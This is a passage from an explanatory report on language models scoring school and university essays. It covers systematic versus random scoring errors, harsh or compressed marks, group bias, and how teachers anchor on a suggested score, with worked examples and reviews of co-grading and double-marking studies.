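Accuracy on other school work is weak evidence of accuracy on essays. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), GPT-5 reached a QWK of 0.95 on mathematics answers worth up to 4 points and matched the human score 84 per cent of the time.

### Two scorers with the same average error

None of these averages tells a teacher what kind of mistake to expect. Random errors raise some marks and lower others, with no connection to the kind of essay or its writer. Systematic errors push the same kind of essay in the same direction every time. Eight invented essays, marked out of 20, are enough to show why this matters:

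| Essay | Reference score | Scorer D | Scorer E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| 4 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | 17 | 13 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| 7 | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| 8 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| Average gap, ignoring direction | | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average gap, counting direction | | 0 | −1.0 |
| QWK | | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Scorers D and E each score four essays exactly right and miss the other four by two points. Scorer D scores some essays too high and others too low, and makes these errors on both weak and strong essays. Scorer E scores every essay that deserves 15 or more two points too low.

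Suppose the teacher opens essay 8. Both scorers propose 16, so the screen looks the same whichever one produced the score. The teacher thinks the essay might be worth 18. If teachers' own marks vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier example, then even if 16 were exactly right, a teacher would give 18 or more about one time in six. A two-point gap on one essay is therefore weak evidence of an error, and deferring to the 16 seems reasonable.

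The teacher could instead compare essays. This would reveal that Scorer D ranks essay 1 above essay 3, although essay 3 is clearly better. Scorer E never ranks a weaker essay above a stronger one. Its only ranking error is a tie between essays 4 and 5, so a teacher comparing the essays would find almost nothing wrong.

Scorer E's error becomes clear only when the teacher averages the gaps between their own scores and the proposed ones. If the teacher marks 16 strong essays before seeing the proposed scores, the average gap will be about 2 points with a standard error of 0.5, which is far too large to be chance. Few teachers have 16 strong essays in a class, and few mark essays before looking at the proposed scores. Over a year, Scorer D's errors will partly cancel out for each pupil, but Scorer E will score a strong writer two points too low on every test.

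Some systematic errors can be detected from just a few essays when there are human scores to compare against. Kucia and colleagues calculated how many essays are needed to statistically distinguish an average error from zero. For Llama 3.1 70B's grammar scores on ELLIPSE, five essays were enough. Its overall scores on ASAP 2.0 with the full rubric had an average error of only 0.05 points, and detecting it took 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other.

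### Harsh or generous overall

Most recent tests find that models mark essays lower than humans do. Of the twelve models Sunkavalli tested on the Brazilian essays, eleven marked lower than the humans. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the models' average errors ranged from 30 points too high to 189 too low. All twelve correlated about equally well with the human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56, so a school choosing between them by correlation would have missed how much they differed in harshness. On ASAP, all eleven models marked lower than the humans, by an average of 12 to 31 per cent of the scale, while the two trained humans differed from each other by about 1 per cent.

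Scoring errors matter most at a pass mark. With the pass mark set at 600, 56 per cent of all the Brazilian essays passed on the human score but failed when Amazon's Nova Lite scored them. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate the model's average error and corrected for it. The share of essays wrongly failed dropped to 10 per cent, but 16 per cent were now wrongly passed. The correction removed the model's general harshness but not the errors that varied from essay to essay.

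Other studies found the opposite. The models that Seßler and colleagues tested on German pupils' stories mostly scored too high. In *Beyond Red Pen*, ChatGPT gave dermatology students slightly higher marks than human assessors did for the clinical reasoning in their reflective assignments. Even a single model can err both ways. Claude Opus 4.6 marked the British psychology assignments 3.4 to 4.2 points out of 100 too low, and was also harsh on the ENEM and ASAP essays. But *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) found the same model too generous by 0.68 marks out of 20 on handwritten computer graphics exams. That test covered only 20 papers, with the lecturer as the only human marker, and the exam mixed multiple-choice questions, drawings and short answers. Still, a teacher who finds a model harsh on one task cannot assume it will be harsh on another.

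AlGhamdi's review of earlier work suggests that the prompt can also affect the direction of scoring errors. In one study, ChatGPT marked short clinical answers too generously unless it had a rubric written for the question.

Model updates can also change the direction or the size of the error. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Brazilian essays 133 points lower than version 4.5 did, while the newer of two Nova Lite versions scored them 125 points higher than the older one. A teacher who had learned to add a little to every score the old Nova Lite proposed would start over-marking after the update.

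A model's scoring error can differ between criteria within one essay. On ELLIPSE, given a prompt that named only the criteria, Llama 3.1 70B marked grammar 1.04 points too low on a five-point scale and cohesion only 0.12 too low. On DREsS, it marked language half a point too low and content 0.18 too high. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human markers lower their expectations for young writers and learners of English, while the models had no information about the writers' age or whether they were learning English. If the phone essay's 12 came from a model like this, the language mark would be the first thing to check. Harsh AI marks may be more dangerous than generous ones, since teachers seem readier to accept them.

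### Too few top and bottom marks

Models also tend to give marks too close to the middle of the scale, which researchers call compression. Weak essays score too high and strong ones too low, so the average error can be close to zero even when many pupils have the wrong mark.

The best-known early example is from ETS, the American testing organisation. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) had GPT-4o score argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12, on questions such as whether schools should allow phones. GPT-4o received the human markers' scoring guide but no marked examples. The Hechinger Report published figures from a June 2024 draft covering 13,121 essays. On a scale of 1 to 6, the humans' scores averaged 3.7 and GPT-4o's averaged 2.8. The humans gave 732 essays a 6, and GPT-4o gave three essays a 6. Another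 1,221 essays got a 5 from the humans and a 3 from GPT-4o.

GPT-4o favoured the middle scores even when it had examples to follow. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) gave it a sample essay for each score and told it what percentage of essays usually receive that score. It then marked about 5,200 essays from ASAP 2.0 and gave none of them the top score of 6. That score was rare in the dataset, but at the 0.61 per cent stated in the prompt, about 30 essays should have received it. GPT-4o also gave fewer 1s, 2s and 5s than the human markers, and more 3s and 4s.

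The three models of 2026 that Corsi and colleagues tested also gave marks that were too close together. On average, they gave assignments with a human mark below 50 11.6 points too many, and those with a First (70 or above) 11.9 too few. When human markers put two assignments ten points apart, the models put them about three points apart.

Part of this pattern comes from how researchers measure it. An essay with a very high human mark is more likely than others to have had a lenient marker or a lucky day, so even a perfect second scorer would tend to mark it lower. Corsi and colleagues had only one human mark per assignment, so their figures of nearly 12 points are probably too large. Sunkavalli avoided this problem on ASAP by sorting the essays by one human's scores and measuring the models' errors against the other's. Compression was still common, but it depended on the task. All eleven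 models compressed the marks on two of the four essay sets. There was no compression on the third, and on the fourth, which consists of long narratives, most models spread the marks too widely.

This bunching of marks in the middle is also hard to remove. Corsi and colleagues told the models to avoid it, but the instruction made none of them more accurate. They also tried correcting the marks afterwards. Adding 3.9 points to every mark from Claude reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. When they also stretched the marks to match the human spread, QWK rose from 0.46 to 0.49, but the average error increased to 7.6 because the stretching magnified the mistakes along with the real differences. A developer who optimised for QWK would therefore choose the version that marks individual pupils less accurately.

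Checking a score with a second chatbot gives a teacher weaker evidence than it seems to, because the three models made similar mistakes despite coming from different companies. All three erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. They agreed with one another most at Manchester, even though that was where they agreed least with the human markers.

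### Length and polish

Critics of older AES systems showed that a program could match human scores by rewarding long essays and rare words. Current models do not consistently reward length more than people do. In Kucia and colleagues' data, essay length correlated with human scores at 0.71 on ASAP 2.0 and with Llama 3.1 70B's scores at 0.47. The two correlations were nearly equal on DREsS, and the model's was higher on ELLIPSE, at 0.33 against 0.18. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the ASAP result shows the model following the rubric more strictly than humans do, but the model may instead be missing good content. Longer exam essays often contain more argument, so a scorer that misses it would also show a weaker correlation with length.

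The evidence that models respond to polish is better. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, mostly to do with vocabulary, sentences and errors. Together with the university, these features explained 11 per cent of the variation in human marks and 32 to 37 per cent of the variation in each model's marks. Some of this difference is expected because individual human marks contain more random variation, which no feature could predict. Assignments with complex sentences tended to get higher marks from the models. Human marks had no detectable link with complex sentences, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a link almost as strong as the models'.

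A model is more likely to mark too low when an essay is clumsy but well argued, and too high when it is fluent but empty. The second error is harder for a hurried teacher to catch, because the fluency that may have raised the model's mark also makes the essay pleasant to skim.

### Differences between groups of pupils

In the ETS draft, GPT-4o scored essays by white, Black and Hispanic pupils about 0.9 points lower than human raters did, and essays by Asian American pupils about 1.1 points lower, at 3.2 instead of 4.3. The model had no information about the pupils' ethnicity, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

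The Hechinger Report pointed out that Asian American pupils had the highest human scores, so the model's reluctance to give a 6 may have hit them most. The general average fell from 3.7 with human scorers to 2.8 with GPT-4o, and the Asian American average fell from 4.3 to 3.2, as would happen if GPT-4o's marks rose by only two-thirds of a point for every point on the human scale. That pattern alone could explain the larger drop for Asian American pupils, even if the model treated equally good essays the same. A 4 for an Asian American pupil who deserved a 6 is wrong whatever the cause, but to find the cause, researchers would have to compare pupils from different groups whose essays deserve the same score.

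Burleigh and colleagues did not find this penalty when they tested the same model, with sample essays, on a different collection. GPT-4o's average score for Asian and Pacific Islander pupils did not differ significantly from the human average, and the differences for other groups were small. Both GPT-4o and the human markers scored Black pupils clearly below Asian pupils, which could reflect the quality of the essays or a bias that the model and the markers share.

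The closest evidence for newer models concerns first language. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on 480 essays and had it score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test by speakers of 11 languages. At each of the test's three proficiency levels, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages. Comparing writers within a level avoids much of the problem with the ETS averages, but with only three levels, the groups' essays may still differ in quality within each one. No published study appears to have checked the 2026 models for differences by ethnicity, so it is unknown whether they repeat the ETS result.

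Older systems sometimes erred in the other direction. According to The Hechinger Report, e-rater, a feature-based program from ETS, tended to give TOEFL writers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than humans did. This may be because some had memorised well-constructed but off-topic paragraphs, which human markers detected and the program did not.

Teachers can bias a score by telling the model about the pupil. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of language models in education, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical pieces of writing with different descriptions of the pupil. Mentioning a low income or an underperforming school tended to lower the score. That model is long out of date, but such details are easy to leave out of the prompt. Leaving them out may not prevent the bias, because models can infer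 some of a writer's background from the text. Corsi and colleagues cite research in which the bias was strongest when the model inferred the background correctly.

A teacher is unlikely to notice a group difference of this size in one class. Suppose five of the 27 pupils belong to the affected group and lose an extra quarter of a point on a six-point scale, while the model's errors on individual essays have a standard deviation of 0.8 points (an invented figure). The difference between the two groups' average errors would then have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the teacher could not reliably tell a real penalty of 0.25 points from chance variation.

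## How reliance is measured, and whether assisted teachers score better

Teachers who see a model's scores can become more accurate on average and yet do worse on the essays the model gets wrong. In a hypothetical example with 100 essays, the model gets 80 right, meaning within one point of the reference score. One group of teachers marks the essays without the model's scores, and a similar group marks them with the scores visible.

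| Essays marked correctly | Model right (80 essays) | Model wrong (20 essays) | All 100 essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Unaided teachers | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Assisted teachers | 76 | 5 | 81 |

Teachers' accuracy rises from 70 to 81 per cent with the model's help. They mark one more essay correctly than the model does alone, so this counts as complementary performance. But on the 20 essays that the model gets wrong, which are largely why schools keep a teacher in the process, the number of correct marks falls from 10 to 5.

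Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the model is right:

Change in accuracy = a × gain − (1 − a) × loss

Here a is the share of essays that the model gets right. The gain is the rise in teachers' accuracy on those essays, from 75 to 95 per cent, or 0.20. The loss is the fall on the other essays, from 50 to 25 per cent, or 0.25. With a = 0.8, the overall change in accuracy is 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.11. If teachers behaved the same way with a model that was right on only half the essays, the change would be 0.10 − 0.125 = −0.025, so the model would make them less accurate. The break-even point is about 56 per cent. GPT-5.4 agreed with human markers much better at Cambridge than at Manchester Metropolitan, so teachers who respond to a model in the same way could become more accurate at one university and less accurate at another.

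The average also doesn't show which pupils lose correct marks. If the model, like Scorer E, marks only strong essays too low, all five losses fall on strong writers.

### Counting over-reliance

The simplest measures express over-reliance and under-reliance as rates:

Over-reliance rate = wrong suggestions accepted / wrong suggestions shown

Under-reliance rate = right suggestions wrongly rejected / right suggestions shown

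The assisted teachers incorrectly scored 4 of the 80 essays that the model got right, so their under-reliance rate is 5 per cent. Calculating their over-reliance rate requires more information, because on a 20-point scale a teacher's wrong mark may differ from the model's. If 13 of their 15 wrong marks on the other 20 essays match the model's wrong score, the over-reliance rate is 13/20, or 65 per cent.

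Some of those 13 errors would have happened anyway. A teacher who, like the model, overrates fluent but empty essays will give the same inflated mark without seeing the model's score. Suppose the unaided teachers gave the model's wrong score on 4 of the 20 essays. The suggestions then caused the difference between the assisted and unaided rates, which is 65 − 20 = 45 percentage points, or nine essays. The model's score replaced a correct mark on five of these essays and a different wrong mark on the other four. Those four wrong marks may have been closer to the reference score than the model's score was, or further from it.

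Published studies disagree on which of these cases to count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight under-reliance. Under the older definition, a person who starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong has over-relied on it. A newer definition excludes such cases because the advice may not have affected the decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone abandons a correct decision after wrong advice. By that rule, the teachers over-relied on 5 essays instead of 13, so one study could report 25 per cent and another 65 per cent for the same behaviour.

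The newer approach uses a pair of measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas. In terms of marking, they are:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first marks corrected after right advice / all wrong first marks that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first marks kept despite wrong advice / all right first marks that met wrong advice

Suppose the same teachers had marked all 100 essays alone and then revised some of their marks, always by adopting the model's score. Where the model was right, they would have corrected 16 of their 20 wrong marks, for a relative AI reliance of 0.80. Where the model was wrong, they would have kept 5 of their 10 right marks and replaced the other 5 with the model's wrong scores, for a relative self-reliance of 0.50.

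Many studies also report the switch fraction, or how often people who disagree with the advice change their decision to match it. The teachers would have disagreed with the model on 36 essays and switched on 25 of them, or 69 per cent. Those 25 switches include 16 corrections, 5 new errors and 4 changes from one wrong mark to another, so the switch fraction cannot show whether switching made the marks more accurate.

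Measures that compare a first mark with a final one require people to decide before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review. In a school, the model's score is usually on the screen when the teacher opens the essay, so there is no first mark to compare with. A teacher who has already chosen a mark may also defend it more firmly than one who is still undecided, in which case these experiments would underestimate over-reliance in ordinary use. Twenty of the 22 also used lay people or crowdworkers, who have less expertise and less at stake than a teacher.

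A questionnaire about trust cannot replace these counts. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* stresses that over-reliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. A teacher who distrusts the model but has 26 essays left to mark may still accept the 12.

### Measuring partial shifts

These counts miss partial shifts, such as a teacher's move from 16 to 14 after seeing a proposed 12. Researchers can measure such shifts with the weight of advice:

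Weight of advice = (final mark − initial mark) / (advice − initial mark)

A teacher who first gives an essay 16, sees the model's score of 12 and then settles on 14 has a weight of advice of (14 − 16)/(12 − 16) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the teacher ignores the advice and 1 if the teacher adopts it. It is undefined when the first mark equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. For example, a teacher who moves from 13 to 14 after seeing a 12 gets a weight of −1 for a one-point change.

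A high weight is not necessarily over-reliance, because averaging two imperfect marks often improves them. If the teacher's and the model's errors are independent and neither marks too high or too low overall, the most accurate combination gives the model's score this weight:

Best weight = sₜ² / (sₜ² + sₘ²)

Here sₜ and sₘ are the standard deviations of the teacher's and the model's errors. If both are 2 points, the best weight is 0.5, and the typical error falls from 2 points to about 1.4. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best weight is about 0.31, so a teacher who moves halfway to the model's score relies on the model too much. If the model marks every essay two points too low, moving halfway lowers every mark by one point, however careful the teacher's initial scoring was.

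A more informative measure compares the weight teachers give to good suggestions with the weight they give to bad ones. Teachers who move halfway towards the model's score in both cases are averaging the two scores rather than judging the suggestion. Their scores may still become more accurate, but a computer could calculate the same average without them.

### The co-grading experiment

Xiao and colleagues tested their own system with 15 markers and 50 essays on the same topic. Ten of the markers were students aged 19 to 23 at a teacher-training university in Beijing, with no marking experience. The other five were high school English teachers who had taught for 8 to 20 years. All 15 were trained on the rubric and first scored the essays alone. They then saw the system's scores, confidence scores and written explanations, and could revise their marks. The table gives the average QWK between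 each group's marks and the reference scores.

| Markers | Alone | With the system | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trainee teachers | 0.5256 | 0.6609 | +0.1353 | 0.01 |
| 5 experienced teachers | 0.7117 | 0.7734 | +0.0617 | 0.13 |
| System alone | 0.7302 | | | |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the system had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The trainees' improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the experienced teachers' smaller improvement could be.

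Xiao and colleagues conclude that the system raises novices to the level of experts, but the assisted trainees were still less accurate than the system. Seeing its scores closed about two-thirds of the gap between the trainees' own QWK and the system's, so the system does help trainees who would otherwise mark alone. Accepting every score would have closed the whole gap, which means that the trainees made the marks less accurate overall when they departed from the system's scores.

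The claim that the assisted trainees reached expert level rests on a test that found no significant difference between them and the unaided experienced teachers (p = 0.27). With ten people in one group and five in the other, such a test can easily miss a real difference. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.15 below the experienced teachers to 0.04 above them. The original gap was 0.19, so the trainees may have caught up completely or may still have been far behind. Only the trainees had the system in this comparison. When both groups had it, the experienced teachers were ahead by 0.11.

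The experienced teachers provide the better evidence for collaborative scoring. Their assisted marks had a higher QWK than either their own first marks or the system's scores, which is complementary performance. The p-value of 0.13 may understate the evidence, because it matches a test for two separate groups, although the same five teachers scored twice. A test that compared each teacher with their own earlier marks would usually be more sensitive. However, all of these tests account only for chance differences in which markers took part. A different 50 essays or another topic could also have changed the result.

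Even a real gain would not show that the experienced teachers recognised the system's mistakes. The teachers and the system were about equally accurate and presumably made somewhat different errors, so averaging their marks could have raised QWK by a similar amount. To attribute the gain to the teachers' judgement, a study would have to show that their revised marks were more accurate than that average.

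The design also leaves open how much of the gain came from the system. Everyone scored the essays alone and then reviewed them with help, and there was no control group that reviewed its marks unaided to show how much a second look improves scores by itself. After 50 essays on one topic, a trainee who has never marked before knows what a typical essay looks like and may want to change the first few marks anyway. Practice is less likely to explain the experienced teachers' improvement, but they too may have corrected slips on the second pass. The markers also received the score, the confidence score and the explanation together, so the main results cannot separate their effects.

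The reference scores may also favour the system. They came from teachers who had marked the exams, and the system was trained on thousands of marks from those same exams, though not on the marks for these 50 essays. If the exam markers were strict about grammar, the system would have learned to be equally strict, and anyone who moved towards its scores would have moved closer to the reference. This could help explain why the system outscored experienced teachers. Xiao and colleagues did not know how many teachers had marked the exams or how well they agreed with one another, so nobody can say how far above 0.77 a perfect marker would have scored.

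### Consensus and speed

The experienced teachers' marks also varied less with the system's help, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of more consistent marking. But markers who all see the same proposed score will agree more closely even if that score is wrong. Suppose five teachers give an essay 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17, and the reference score is 15. If they then see a proposed score of 12 and each moves halfway towards it, their new marks run from 12.5 to 14.5. The spread has halved, but the average has fallen from 15 to 13.5.

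Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, observed this kind of convergence in a simpler task. Crowdworkers read short excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines and chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "family and friends" as a reason to get vaccinated. Without help, the five people who read each excerpt unanimously chose only 8 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's suggestions in advance, the figure was 38 per cent, although the workers had not discussed the excerpts or learned anything new about them.

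The evidence that the scoring system saved time is weak. In a questionnaire, the experienced teachers rated its efficiency 4.4 out of 5 and said they needed less time with it. By then they had already read and marked every essay once, so they could hardly know how long the job would have taken with the system from the start. Such impressions can also differ from measured times. Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although they felt more confident with the suggestions. They spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were, so the suggestions may not have slowed them down, but there was no sign that they saved time.

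The published results also contain no over-reliance rate. QWK improves when markers adopt good suggestions and falls when they adopt bad ones, and the averages show only the net effect. The paper gives a separate result for essays with low confidence scores but does not otherwise divide the essays by how well the system scored them. The trainees' gain of 0.14 could therefore hide a loss like the one in the invented case. Xiao and colleagues call the experiment a pilot and write that further work must establish when people correct their own errors after AI feedback and when unreliable feedback misleads them. Every marker gave a first and a final score for each essay, so anyone with the raw data could answer this by calculating the weight of advice separately for the system's good and bad scores.

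### Later experiments

Since Xiao and colleagues presented this work at a conference in March 2025, researchers have tested several other systems that help people assess long texts. The closest to a repeat is *Enhancing graduate students’ evaluative skills through AI-supported collaborative marking* (Wu, Goh and colleagues, 2026), in which master's students at Hubei University in China marked research papers of about 8,000 words on a scale of 0 to 100. An AI agent built on the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 could look up scoring criteria, example papers and lessons from earlier marking in a collection of about 110,000 words. On 60 papers, the scores of students who marked alone differed from an expert's by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.2 points for students who worked with the agent.

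The agent alone was off by 2.1 points on the full set of 121 papers. If the 60 papers were typical of the set, students and agent together did better than either alone. This would be a stronger result than Xiao and colleagues', and the markers were less experienced.

These results call for caution because Wu and colleagues describe the design in two incompatible ways. In one account, 12 students marked the papers alone and 12 others used the agent. In the other, each paper got one mark from a student alone and one from a student with the agent, and the results table lists 24 students under both conditions. If the groups were separate, the assisted students may have been better markers to begin with. If the same students marked the papers twice, they had a second look at them, as in the Beijing experiment.

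The reference scores came from a single expert. The expert's marks were stable when repeated two weeks later, but they could still reflect personal habits. If the agent's collection included earlier marking by the same expert, the agent would have steered students towards those habits, and the study would have counted this as accuracy.

The small errors are also less impressive than they look, because the marks were close together. Without the collection, DeepSeek missed the expert's scores by only 5.7 points out of 100 on average, yet its total scores had a correlation of −0.10 with the expert's, so it could not tell the better papers from the worse ones. The unaided students' average error of 3.3 points and the assisted students' 1.2 should also be compared with the spread of the expert's marks, since giving every paper the class average might have been almost as accurate as the unaided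 students' scoring.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and best-controlled recent experiment, but it measured the quality of students' revisions rather than teachers' scoring. The randomised trial took place in an American economics course with 354 students, 11 teaching assistants and 1,366 essays. For one assignment, half of the students received comments that the teaching assistants had written alone, and the other half received comments written with AI suggestions. The groups swapped for the other assignment. Revised drafts were better after the AI-assisted comments by half a standard deviation, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile.

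The trial shows that a language model can help markers write comments that students act on, but not that the markers scored more accurately. The system judged whether an essay met each point in the rubric and drafted a comment on each one, but left the scores for the markers to fill in. Students who received the AI-assisted comments did no better on a later test of economics. Because the comments covered every point in the rubric, they may have helped students complete a checklist without helping them understand more.

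Two other studies address the question less directly. In *CoGrader* (2025), users of a system for marking project reports rated the reliability of its first scores at 4.91 and of scores it had revised against benchmark reports at 6.08. These ratings can guide a developer, but a user who accepts wrong scores without noticing will also rate them as reliable. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) compared GPT's grades with a human grader's and recommends using the model as a "second grader" that flags inconsistencies. Because the two graded separately, the comparison cannot predict what an instructor will do after seeing GPT's grade.

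No later experiment appears to have measured whether experienced school teachers score essays more accurately with a language model's scores than without them. The direct evidence still comes from five teachers, 50 essays and a model that is now old. Newer models may propose better scores, but that would not show how teachers respond to wrong ones.

### Why teachers' final marks cannot validate the model

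In collaborative scoring, teachers see the model's proposed marks before they decide on the final ones. Any agreement between the two is therefore partly due to the model's influence, so even if they nearly always match across thousands of essays, that does not show that the model is accurate.

The weight of advice shows how large the effect can be. If a teacher moves a fraction w of the way towards the model's score, the remaining gap is:

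Final mark − model's score = (1 − w) × (initial mark − model's score)

With a weight of 0.5, the gap between each model score and the teacher's mark halves, and the squared gap falls to a quarter. In the earlier five-essay example, Model C marked every essay two points too high and had a QWK of 0.80 against the reference scores of 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. Suppose that a teacher would have given those reference scores but moves halfway towards Model C, awarding 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17. The QWK between the model and the final marks is then 1 − 1/17 = 0.94, although the model has not improved and every pupil's mark is a point too high. If the teacher had accepted every score without reading the essays, the QWK would have been 1.

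Schroeder and colleagues measured this inflation directly. They used the majority choice of five crowdworkers as the correct labels and compared GPT-4's labels with them on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when the workers had seen no suggestions, and the same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 when the workers had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw its own suggestions. Carelessness does not seem to explain the increase, since workers with suggestions failed simple comprehension checks about as often as workers without them.

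The suggestions also changed what workers found in the excerpts. Workers with GPT-4's suggestions found 19 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while unaided workers found four. Trained teachers marking whole essays may give a model less weight than crowdworkers do with short excerpts. But any positive weight makes the model look better than it is, and it is impossible to tell by how much from the final marks alone.

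Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem because their reference scores came from teachers who had marked the exams without the system. A school can easily run into it when applying Sunkavalli's correction for a harsh or generous model. If the school estimated Model C's average error from the marks of the teacher who moved halfway towards the model's scores, it would find a gap of one point instead of two. Subtracting one point from every score would still leave each one a point too high. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that statistical corrections in general cannot remove a systematic error that the human reference labels share. The school would need marks from teachers who had not seen Model C's scores.

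## How a suggested score moves the teacher's mark

Exam boards dealt with suggested scores long before language models. When a second examiner checks a script, the board can leave the first examiner's mark on the page or remove it. Leaving it is easier, and the first examiner's comments may point out something the second would miss. But the second examiner then sees the first mark before judging the work.

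### Second markers who can see the first mark

In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, Murphy (1979) had two senior examiners for the GCE, a British school exam, re-mark photocopies of the same 200 scripts. Half of the copies still showed the original marks and comments. Removing these considerably changed how closely the examiners' marks agreed with the original marks and with each other.

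In *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, Vidal Rodeiro (2007) obtained three new marks for each of 200 scripts, marked out of 60, from a Classical Greek literature exam for 16-year-olds. Two assistant examiners marked clean copies. Two senior or experienced examiners each marked 100 clean copies and 100 copies that still had the first examiner's marks and comments, so together they marked every script both ways.

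| Second markers | First mark visible | Average gap from first mark | Same mark | Within three marks | Scripts needing a third opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant examiners | No | 2.16 | 16% | 78% | 11 |
| Senior examiners | No | 1.97 | 17% | 87% | 5 |
| Senior examiners | Yes | 0.67 | 50% | 98% | 0 |

Seeing the first mark cut the average gap between it and the senior examiners' marks by about two-thirds. If the examiners formed the same opinions as on the clean copies and then moved towards the mark they saw, they gave that mark a weight of about 0.66. With that weight, a teacher who would have given the phone essay 15 would give it 13 after seeing a 12. Examiners marked five or six scripts an hour whether the copies were clean or annotated, although some had expected the annotated ones to go faster.

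The last column of the table matters most for catching errors. A script went to the principal examiner when the new mark differed from the first by more than 10 per cent of the scale. This happened 16 times with clean copies and never with annotated ones. Vidal Rodeiro counts this as a possible advantage in a large exam, because reconciling marks costs money, but it is a drawback for a school that relies on the second marker to notice mistakes.

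She suggests that the agreement was closer either because the examiners could not ignore the earlier mark or because the comments helped them see why it was right. The assistant examiners had seen neither the earlier marks nor the comments, so their marks offer a rough check. The original marks correlated with theirs at 0.954, and the senior examiners' marks on the annotated copies correlated at 0.955, so the second marking added almost nothing by this measure. Averaging each original mark with the senior examiner's mark on the clean copy would have raised the correlation to about 0.961, based on the published correlations and spreads. The differences are small, but a second opinion seems more useful when the person giving it has not seen the first.

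The study also covered 200 scripts from an English exam on literature and imaginative writing, which is closer to essay scoring. The original marks averaged 22.1 out of 40. The two senior examiners gave an average of 25.3 on clean copies but 22.7 on annotated copies, so about four-fifths of the gap between their marks and the original ones disappeared. Nobody knows whose standard was right. But if the original marks had all been too low, as Scorer E's are for strong essays, the senior examiners would have corrected only a small part of the error on annotated copies.

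A first marker's comments can also affect what the second marker looks at. Vidal Rodeiro cites older work suggesting that a second examiner may be more likely to miss something important if the first examiner missed it too. The annotated scripts had both marks and comments, so her experiment can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the comments.

In *Are Moderators Moderate?*, Garry, McCool and O'Neill studied politics exams in which a moderator reviews the first marker's grade. As anchoring would predict, the gap between the moderator's grade and the first marker's was smaller than the gap between the grades of two independent markers.

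Information about a pupil's earlier performance can also act as an anchor. *Herkunftsbezogene Disparitäten bei Lehrkrafturteilen*, a German text on how pupils' backgrounds affect teachers' judgements, describes a 2009 study in which Dünnebier, Gräsel and Krolak-Schwerdt varied the information teachers received about a pupil's earlier performance. The teachers' assessments shifted towards that information.

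### The same wrong mark from an AI or a colleague

In all these studies the earlier judgement came from a person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers treat a program's mark differently from a colleague's. They recruited 1,339 serving teachers from regular day schools across Greece. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own field, such as mathematics, science or Greek, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers had chosen this mark, and it was always wrong. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given it, and the others read that an algorithmic grading system had.

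The exercise had five answers, and a list beside it stated which were right and which were wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was three points too low. In the lenient version, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was three points too high. Teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. They then entered their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

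Gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3 in either version, and a teacher who gave the fair mark had a gap of 0.

| Proposed mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (677 teachers) | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.200 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
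| Too lenient (662 teachers) | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.117 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a colleague. If every teacher had either kept the harsh 5 or given the fair 8, the average marks would correspond to 46 in 100 teachers keeping the 5 when they believed it came from a colleague, and 53 in 100 when they believed it came from an AI.

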